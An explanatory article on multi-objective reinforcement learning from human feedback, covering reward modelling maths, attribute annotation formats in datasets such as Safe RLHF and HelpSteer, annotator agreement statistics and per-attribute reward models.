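# Training AI on separately rated attributes: multi-objective learning from human feedback and the limits set by annotation cost and fixed attribute lists

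## Learning from human feedback with one score or several

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. In the ordinary form, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This choice, made without naming any particular quality, is an *overall preference*. Multi-objective RLHF asks annotators to judge each response separately on named qualities, or *attributes*, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and correctness. A judgement of a response on one attribute is an *attribute annotation*, which can be a rating, a ranking, a marked passage or a yes/no check.

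Attributes are rated separately because they conflict. For example, a model that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful. Multi-objective learning keeps most of the ordinary training procedure but changes its inputs, so this section describes the ordinary procedure first.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF combines three processes, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 prompts,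 to produce the starting policy. (A *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.) Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of many further prompts. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

From these comparisons developers train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The link between numbers and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

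$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is one point and 88% if it is two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one. This loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

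A score of 3 means nothing by itself, because adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The size of the gap between two responses' scores reflects how consistently annotators choose one over the other, not how much better they think it is. A response that nine in ten annotators mildly prefer earns a larger gap than one that six in ten strongly prefer.

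In the last stage the reward model stands in for the annotators. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

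averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The number $\beta$ sets how much reward a given departure has to earn.

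One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is only accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far enough from them will produce high-scoring responses that no annotator would endorse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward model, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response.

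With the penalty, the best policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability that the starting policy gives each response by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

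Suppose that the starting policy gives response A 20% of the time and response B 80%, and that A scores one point higher. The best policy gives A about 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.98% at $\beta = 0.1$. Some projects use even lower values. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a $\beta$ of 0.05, cut to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. Reward models differ in the range of their scores, so a value of $\beta$ from one project does not transfer directly to another. Under the formula, a $\beta$ of 0.05 means that a one-point gap multiplies the odds of A over B by about 485 million. A finite training run may not get that far, so the formula is best read as describing the policy that training moves towards.

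This objective is still the standard one. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, states it in the same form and reviews three algorithms for pursuing it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT used, limits the size of each update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for $\pi^*$ so that developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

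### What one score leaves out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose ten kilograms in two weeks. Answer A warns that this is dangerous, suggests seeing a doctor and offers little else. Answer B gives a day-by-day plan of near-fasting. Of 100 annotators, 60 pick A because B could hurt someone, and 40 pick B because it answers the question. The Bradley-Terry fit scores A higher than B by $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.4 points.

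The same split can arise when the question is how to poach an egg, both answers are safe, and 60 of 100 annotators find the first slightly clearer. The lead is again 0.4 points. The data are identical to those from the earlier case, where people disagreed about whether safety outweighs usefulness, even though here they see hardly any difference between the answers. In both cases, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would take a policy that started out giving the two answers equally often and make it give the favourite 98% of the time.

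The diet question is invented, but *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a user asks for advice on becoming a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, which makes it the less harmful of the two. The other is rated more helpful because it is more complete and better organised. An annotator who has to name one winner must first decide which attribute counts for more. Project instructions can specify the priority, but it can change between stages of a project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in the training comparisons, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same pair of responses could get opposite labels.

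In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as the attribute an annotator had in mind or the annotator's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The rule counts how often a response wins but ignores by how much. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training therefore suppresses the topic, which benefits the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

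In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained mainly on one attribute did much worse than chance on the other, which shows that the two conflict. But a single reward model trained on both sets learned to favour help on ordinary requests and polite refusal on harmful ones, and larger models handled the mixture better. A single score can evidently reflect both attributes, at least where the prompt indicates which should dominate (the harmlessness data came from people deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). It is less useful to a developer who later wants a slightly more cautious model, because the two judgements can no longer be separated.

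### Several scores at once

The alternative is to keep the scores apart. With $K$ attributes, each response gets a *reward vector*, $\mathbf{r}(x,y) = (r_1(x,y), \dots, r_K(x,y))$. To train a policy on it, the simplest method is a *weighted sum*, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, write as

$$R(x,y,\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

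The result is again a single number, which replaces $r$ in the penalised objective. The trade-off is now explicit, and a developer can change it without asking annotators anything new.

This example adds two answers to the earlier diet question. C explains why the target is unsafe and gives a slower plan, and D refuses without explanation. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 3. The helpfulness column follows the instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), under which raters ignore safety when they judge helpfulness and give an unexplained refusal 0.

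| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at 0.7 / 0.3 | Sum at 0.6 / 0.4 | Sum at 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warning, see a doctor | 1 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| B: near-fasting plan | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| C: slower plan, with reasons | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D: bare refusal | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the winner from the slower plan to the fasting plan, and nobody would guess that from the weights alone. This is one of the objections that *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) raises to choosing a trade-off in advance, because engineers then make a decision that belongs to someone else, without fully knowing its consequences.

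Some comparisons don't require weights. D is as harmless as A but less helpful, so A is better whichever attribute matters more. The ranking of A, B and C, however, depends on the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that reward vectors give only a partial ordering; ranking the rest requires information about priorities. One policy *dominates* another if its average score is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable results that nothing dominates, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

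If these four answers are the only ones possible, then always giving A, always giving B and always giving C are all on the front. Policies may also mix. Tossing a coin between A and B averages 2 for helpfulness and 1.5 for harmlessness, which C dominates. A coin toss between A and C averages 1.5 and 2.5, which nothing dominates, so it belongs to the front too. (Whether a weighted sum can reach every point on the front depends on assumptions, one of them being that such mixtures are allowed.)

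Separate scores also make a model's choices easier to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single score, the robot can explain only that swerving would have lowered expected value by 3.451, and its owner learns nothing useful from this. With separate scores, it can explain that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute that estimate or the priority the robot gave to avoiding the dog.

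### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Papers in this field often describe their feedback as "fine-grained", and the word covers three different things.

It can mean rating more attributes, such as scoring the diet answers for correctness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. It can mean locating problems more precisely, such as marking down only the sentence in B that tells the reader to stop drinking water, rather than the whole answer. Or it can mean using a finer scale, such as rating harmlessness from 0 to 3 instead of yes or no.

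In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) use "fine-grained" to mean both scoring parts of an answer and scoring separate attributes. In their example, a model answers a question about boiling water at high altitude in two sentences, the first of which is false. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35. Their reward models give the first sentence +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, the second sentence +0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, and the whole answer +0.3 for completeness.

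Feedback can be finer in one of these senses without being finer in the others. Another of their experiments used toxicity as the only attribute but scored the text after every sentence instead of only at the end. Toxicity, measured from 0 to 1 on the worst of four samples per prompt, fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 with one score for the whole text and 0.192 for the untrained model. This gain came from the location of the scores alone, so it is not evidence for using more attributes. A finer scale doesn't require named attributes either. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rate overall quality from 1 to 7. Song also treats the granularity of judgements and the number of objectives as separate design choices. Multi-objective RLHF is about the number of attributes, and a project can use it with or without finer locations or scales.

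Adding attributes raises two questions. The first is whether the extra detail is worth the cost of annotation, since somebody has to judge every response on each attribute. Casper and colleagues count the trade-off between the cost and the quality of feedback among the fundamental limits of the method, because budgets are finite. The second question is whether a list of attributes drawn up in advance can cover what people value. The person asking about losing ten kilograms in two weeks may have an eating disorder, and two versions of answer C could both score 2 and 2 while one is gentle and the other contemptuous. The reward vector doesn't favour the gentle one, so if the trained policy is still more likely to produce it, that is because the starting policy was and the KL penalty kept the trained policy close to it.

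## What an attribute is and how people annotate it

An attribute's name leaves much of its meaning open. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. To make an attribute definite, a project must turn it into a task with a question, a set of permitted answers and instructions for hard cases. Two projects that use the same name but ask different questions are therefore measuring different attributes. If $S_k$ is the set of permitted answers for attribute $k$, then annotator $i$'s rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is a value $a_{ik}(x,y) \in S_k$.

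Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA told the annotators of *HelpSteer*, a dataset of about 37,000 rated responses, that a correct response contains no mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for. In one of the annotators' training examples, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response just copies the passage's first sentence. The sentence is true, but the response gets only 1 out of 4 for correctness, a level meant for responses that are mostly wrong or incomplete. Wu and colleagues ask about false statements and missing information separately, so under their instructions the same response would fail only on completeness.

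The question put to annotators also matters more than what the developers had in mind. Wang and colleagues describe complexity as intellectual depth, but their instructions to annotators focus on vocabulary and sentence structure. Annotators following those instructions would rate a profound argument in plain words as simple, even though it is complex by the developers' description.

Some attributes don't run from bad to good. A verbosity rating of 4 means that a response is long for what the prompt called for, and somebody has to decide later whether to reward that.

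### Four ways to ask

Projects mostly use one of four formats. To compare them, here is an invented response to the earlier question about losing ten kilograms in two weeks:

> (1) Losing ten kilograms in two weeks is unsafe. (2) Aim for half a kilogram a week by eating about 500 fewer calories a day. (3) Drinking lemon juice before breakfast also burns fat. (4) Remember that losing ten kilograms in two weeks is unsafe.

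Sentence 2 is reasonable advice, sentence 3 is false, and sentence 4 repeats sentence 1.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had annotators first label each response safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other attribute each time. The response above would probably rank below the near-fasting plan from the earlier example on helpfulness, because the user asked for a two-week plan, and above it on harmlessness. It would probably also be labeled safe, although a strict annotator might count the lemon juice as misinformation about safety.

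The safety label records whether an answer is safe. A ranking can't show this because it only orders the answers, and the less harmful of two answers may still be dangerous.

HelpSteer uses ratings from 0 to 4, with a written description of every level. Applied to the invented response, the descriptions lead to something like this:

| Attribute | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | Mostly what the user needs, with room for improvement |
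| Correctness | 2 | Level 3 allows no misleading information, and sentence 3 is misleading |
| Coherence | 3 | Clear, but it repeats itself |
| Complexity | 1 | Everyday vocabulary |
| Verbosity | 1 | Short, though an editor could still cut a sentence |

The HelpSteer annotators rated each response on its own, partly to limit their workload, because doubling the number of responses doubles the number of ratings but roughly quadruples the number of pairwise comparisons. For the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses to the same prompt one after the other. They had found that this made the ratings better calibrated, since an annotator who has just read both responses is more likely to give a much better one a much higher helpfulness rating. The HelpSteer2 instructions also include tick-boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect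 information or repetition, and a pass/fail question on safety.

Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the faulty parts of a response. Each annotator saw a question, some Wikipedia passages, a human-written reference answer and the model's response. The annotator highlighted two types of error: text that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that the passages contradict or don't support. A third type, missing information, applies to the response as a whole. In the invented response, an annotator would highlight sentence 3 as a factual error and sentence 4 as a repetition, and would record which earlier text it repeats. If both the passages and the reference answer recommend seeing a doctor, the annotator would mark that advice as missing. Finally, the annotator would rewrite the response to correct the errors.

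Annotators can give each highlighted span only one error type, and they mark a span that is both irrelevant and false as irrelevant. If the response had included a false aside about a film star's diet, the annotator would have marked it only as irrelevant. In Wu and colleagues' data, 76% of highlighted spans were marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% as factual errors. The 24% understates how often the model made things up, because it excludes false statements that were also irrelevant.

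The fourth format is a list of rules, each checked separately. DeepMind used it in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. One of the rules is "Do not pretend to have a human identity" (DeepMind, 2022). Thompson's *DeepMind Sparrow Dialogue model* reproduces the list of 23 rules. Under rules 20 to 23, Sparrow's statements should make sense in context, stay on topic, address the user's query and avoid needless repetition. The invented response breaks only the last of these. Rule 19, against statements that could harm the user or anyone else, is harder to apply, because lemon juice is harmless in itself but someone may rely on it.

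The false sentence may not affect the Safe RLHF rankings, since the response would probably win on harmlessness and lose on helpfulness without it too. It lowers the correctness rating in HelpSteer, but that format doesn't record which sentence was false. Wu and colleagues' format does record this. Sparrow's rules 20 to 23 don't cover the false sentence, and DeepMind dealt with factual claims partly by having Sparrow quote web sources. The repetition counts against coherence in HelpSteer, shares a category with irrelevance in Wu and colleagues' data, and has its own rule in Sparrow.

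### Who chose the attributes

The table below lists the attributes in five well-known datasets. The last, PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), is related to the Safe RLHF data and comes from the same university.

| Dataset | Attributes | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Helpfulness or harmlessness, in separate comparisons | People |
| Open Assistant | Quality, creativity, humour, toxicity | Volunteers |
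| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Contractors |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness, instruction-following and others | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness, 19 categories of harm, three levels of severity | People and AI together |

Developers usually choose the attributes themselves, often in reaction to an earlier dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained models on Open Assistant data, some responses were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. For HelpSteer, they added four attributes to helpfulness, one for each fault. They left out creativity and humour, which suit a story but can harm a business document. In the Open Assistant data, creativity correlates with overall quality at only 0.34, and humour at −0.10.

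Wang and colleagues don't present their list as exhaustive. In a regression, their four attributes together account for 73% of the variance in helpfulness ratings. The other 27% could come from random error or from qualities the annotators weren't asked to rate, and the regression can't separate the two.

They also declined to use *AI labels*, which are annotations made by a language model instead of a person. UltraFeedback got its ratings this way. They objected that nobody understood GPT-4's biases as an annotator well enough, and that OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to develop competing models.

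Safety lists have drawn on a wider range of people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in *Deepmind's new chatbot is more helpful, correct and harmless* that DeepMind based Sparrow's rules partly on conversations with experts and partly on existing work on harmful speech. Ji and colleagues settled on their 19 categories after several rounds of discussion with their annotators. They took ideas for their severity levels from the US Congress, film and video-game rating bodies, the US emergency-management agency and Anthropic's safety policy. People can deal with a minor harm themselves, a moderate one needs the government or professionals to step in, and a severe one needs national or international resources.

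The choice of categories still reflects where the developers work. The 14 categories in Safe RLHF include one for controversial topics and politics. The 19 in PKU-SafeRLHF drop that category but add one for endangering national security, and its examples of minor harm include private discussion of "reactionary topics", which developers in many other countries would probably not count as a harm at all.

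Categories in longer lists also overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime correlate at 0.55, and insults overlap with discrimination. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between dividing harms finely and keeping the categories distinct, and report that annotators sometimes put the same response in different categories.

### How far annotators agree

If separate questions are clearer than one overall question, annotators should agree more often on the separate questions. Dai and colleagues tested this by asking crowdworkers for an overall preference between responses from the project's first round, which crowdworkers had also judged one attribute at a time. Agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for the overall preference.

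These are raw percentages, and people who choose between two responses at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With $p_e = 0.5$, the three percentages become roughly 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Separate questions clearly help, but even with them the annotators are much closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

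Crowdworkers at first had trouble understanding what Dai and colleagues call "artificially decoupled" attributes, and the researchers wrote two guides to explain the distinction. The researchers checked a tenth of the work and agreed with at least 90% of the annotations on separate attributes, but with fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. The comparison is a little unfair, because they sent back any batch with less than 90% agreement.

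Wu and colleagues had two people annotate each of 300 examples. The two annotators seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed on whether there was irrelevance, repetition or incoherence in 83% of sub-sentences, a factual error in 92% of sentences, and missing information in 85% of responses. These figures, like the much lower ones from Safe RLHF, need correcting for chance. About three quarters of the responses had something missing, so two annotators who ticked "incomplete" at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Calculated from the error rates in the wider dataset, the kappas are very roughly 0.66 for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, 0.82 for factual errors and 0.60 for missing information, which drops from the second-highest agreement to the lowest.

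HelpSteer2 has the fullest record of agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues measured it with a version of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
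| After clearer instructions and quality control | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After removing disputed responses | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

People agree least about coherence, even though it sounds easier to judge than helpfulness. One cause was that the instructions at first left it unclear whether a response had to be consistent with earlier turns of the conversation. Another is probably that nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, and kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when almost everything gets the same rating. Suppose two annotators each give a 4 to 90% of responses and a 3 to the rest. They will agree 82% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 86% of the time, kappa is only 0.22. A low kappa for coherence therefore means that the ratings contain little reliable information about which responses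 are more coherent than others, but it doesn't show that annotators were confused.

The later rows need care for a different reason, which is that the data were filtered. Between the first and second rows, Wang and colleagues clarified the instructions, but they also kept only the three most similar of up to five annotations and dropped annotators who often disagreed with the rest. These two steps would have raised kappa even if nobody's judgement had improved. For the last row, they removed responses on which the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but by only 0.012 for verbosity, which was not used in the selection. The final 0.791 measures agreement in the training data, after NVIDIA and its contractor had discarded about half of all annotations. It is a much weaker measure of how well two people agree when they first read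 a response. Wang and colleagues also accept that some of the disagreements reflected real differences of taste, and the filter removed those along with the mistakes.

### Whether the ratings are separate

Even when annotators agree perfectly, they can give two attributes the same ratings. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.943, so correctness alone accounts for about 89% (0.943²) of the variance in helpfulness. For most responses, the second rating adds very little information to the first.

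One possible explanation is the *halo effect*, in which a single impression affects every rating. An annotator who likes a response gives it high marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence without really considering each one. If that is what happened, the five ratings are closer to one rating recorded five times, and paying for the other four added very little information.

But a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect. The definitions of correctness and helpfulness overlap, since HelpSteer2 counts missing information against correctness, and leaving out half of what the user wanted also makes a response less helpful. The qualities themselves are also related, because a wrong answer to a factual question is seldom useful. Correlations also depend on which responses people rate. In the original HelpSteer, whose responses came from a weaker model, helpfulness had a correlation of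 0.853 with correctness and 0.635 with coherence. In HelpSteer2, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.943 and the correlation with coherence fell to 0.498. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every response is coherent, factual accuracy decides which ones are helpful. HelpSteer2 also used at least three annotators per response where HelpSteer used one, which removes some of the random error that lowers measured correlations.

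A rough calculation suggests that overlap between the attributes does not fully explain the correlation between their ratings. If an annotator's errors on two attributes are independent, the correlation cannot exceed the geometric mean of the two ratings' reliabilities. If we use agreement as a stand-in for reliability, this ceiling is about 0.47 with the first HelpSteer2 kappas for helpfulness and correctness, and about 0.71 with the improved ones. The correlation in the original HelpSteer, which used single annotators, was 0.85. Unless those annotators were much more reliable than their successors, each person's errors on the two attributes must tend to go in the same direction.

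A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would ignorance. An annotator who doesn't know that lemon juice doesn't burn fat will rate the invented response too high on both correctness and helpfulness, and both ratings will be reasonable given what the annotator believes. To distinguish the two causes, a project could give annotators a fact-check of each response before they rate it, or have different people rate different attributes. It could also plant responses that are good on one attribute and bad on another. The HelpSteer2 instructions include one such response, which blames eczema on a tainted soul. It gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, and an annotator influenced by a halo effect would mark down its coherence too.

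The low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, 0.06, is weaker evidence against a halo effect than it seems. Verbosity is neither good nor bad, so a favourable impression of a response would not obviously raise or lower its verbosity rating.

### Ratings with little behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often don't have the opinions their ratings are assumed to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart may give nearly unrelated answers, because they had no settled view and answered to be cooperative. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so changing the wording changes the answer.

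Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. One of them, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 cases in which the same annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a standard friendly greeting, ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

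In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is, so it is closer to attribute annotation. When the same annotator rated two prompts that the researchers considered to mean the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

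The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact of how consistency is measured, because an annotator who gives nearly every prompt a harm rating of 100 is bound to look consistent.

The often-quoted figure of 57% non-attitudes comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who classified 25 of 44 repeated ratings this way, but they had chosen those 44 for being inconsistent. They judged each case by the content being rated. For example, they treated wildly different ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives nobody grounds for a strong opinion. They attributed a 33-point difference in ratings of a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" to a preference built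 on the spot, since the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. These interpretations are sensible, but no one asked the annotators what they had been thinking.

Detailed instructions should help with constructed preferences because they tell annotators which considerations count. They may help even more with another problem that Ghafouri and colleagues raise, which is that annotators can each apply a word consistently but mean different things by it. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any test of whether repeated ratings agree, but will be measuring something other than what the developer intended.

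Attributes also differ in how well they predict what people prefer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, took ten safety rules, such as one against discrimination, and had the language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rate about 140,000 responses on each. The responses came in pairs for which human preferences already existed. For each rule they calculated how often the preferred response had the higher rating, and also the entropy of the ratings,

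$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s) \log p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of responses that received score $s$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. With five possible scores the maximum is about 1.61.

Rules with more scattered ratings, measured by entropy, predicted human preferences less accurately. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's data, −0.96 on data from the Peking University group and −0.93 on the two combined. Li and colleagues suggest that ratings spread evenly over the scale resemble guesses, and they therefore give such rules less weight.

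The scatter here is across responses, and one model produced all the ratings, so the finding doesn't show that people disagree more about some rules than about others. The link between high entropy and low accuracy is also not a general law. A rule that gave every preferred response the top score and every rejected one the bottom score would have an entropy of 0.69 and always be right, while a rule that gave every response the same score would have an entropy of zero and couldn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. Li and colleagues offer a proof that training gives high-entropy rules almost no weight, but it assumes this link by defining a high-entropy rule as one that fails to rate better responses higher. Still, the pattern is strong across the ten rules, and entropy is an easily computed warning sign for developers who have AI labels on many attributes and don't know which to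 trust.

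## Training a reward model for each attribute

Developers turn attribute annotations into a reward vector by training either a separate reward model for each attribute or a single network with an output for each attribute. The choice usually depends on the annotation format, because comparisons suit the Bradley-Terry loss and ratings suit squared error.

### Separate models and shared networks

Safe RLHF has separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, so each set can train its own Bradley-Terry model. For attribute $k$ the loss on one comparison is

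$$L_k = -\log \sigma\big(r_k(x, y_w^{k}) - r_k(x, y_l^{k})\big),$$

where $y_w^{k}$ is the response that won on attribute $k$ and $y_l^{k}$ the one that lost. The winner can change from one attribute to the next. (Safe RLHF's own loss for harm adds a term for the safe/unsafe labels.)

In the diet example, an annotator picks the near-fasting plan as more helpful and the warning as more harmless. A half-trained helpfulness model might score the plan 0.8 and the warning 0.3, a gap of 0.5 in the right direction, for a loss of 0.47. The harmlessness model might score the warning −0.2 and the plan 0.4, a gap of −0.6, for a loss of 1.04. For each model, the next training step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability the model still assigns to the answer the annotator didn't pick. That probability is 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness.

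Separate models can learn from unrelated datasets, but a developer with five attributes then has to run five networks on every response. HelpSteer2's reward models use one. The network reads the prompt and response and produces a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, at the final token. A linear layer then combines those numbers in five different ways to predict the five ratings. With $\hat r_k$ for the prediction and $a_k$ for the annotators' rating, the loss on one response is

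$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \big(\hat r_k(x,y) - a_k(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The invented four-sentence answer from the previous section had ratings of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 1 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the network predicts 2.6, 2.5, 3.4, 1.2 and 1.5, the squared errors are 0.16, 0.25, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.25, which add up to a loss of 0.86. Training moves each output towards its rating and uses all five errors to adjust the network beneath the outputs.

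When annotators disagree, a reward model trained with squared error can learn to predict a score that none of them chose. If two people rate a response 4 for helpfulness and a third rates it 1, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is 3. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 differed by at least two points for 43% of responses. Their model generates a sample of possible reward vectors for each response instead of a single one. The samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that annotators had rated both low and high, but also for 38% of those on which annotators nearly agreed, so separate clusters are only a rough sign that annotators disagreed.

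### What ratings record and comparisons don't

A helpfulness rating of 4 means the same thing for every prompt, but Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, because each prompt's scores can carry an arbitrary offset. As Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper, a response with a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. A developer can select good training examples by setting a cut-off on predicted ratings, but a cut-off on Bradley-Terry scores would mostly favour some prompts over others.

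They also argue that these offsets make it harder to train a policy. That seems true only of algorithms that compare rewards across prompts, where the offsets add noise. The offsets cancel out of the formula for the best policy, and GRPO removes them by subtracting the group's average reward.

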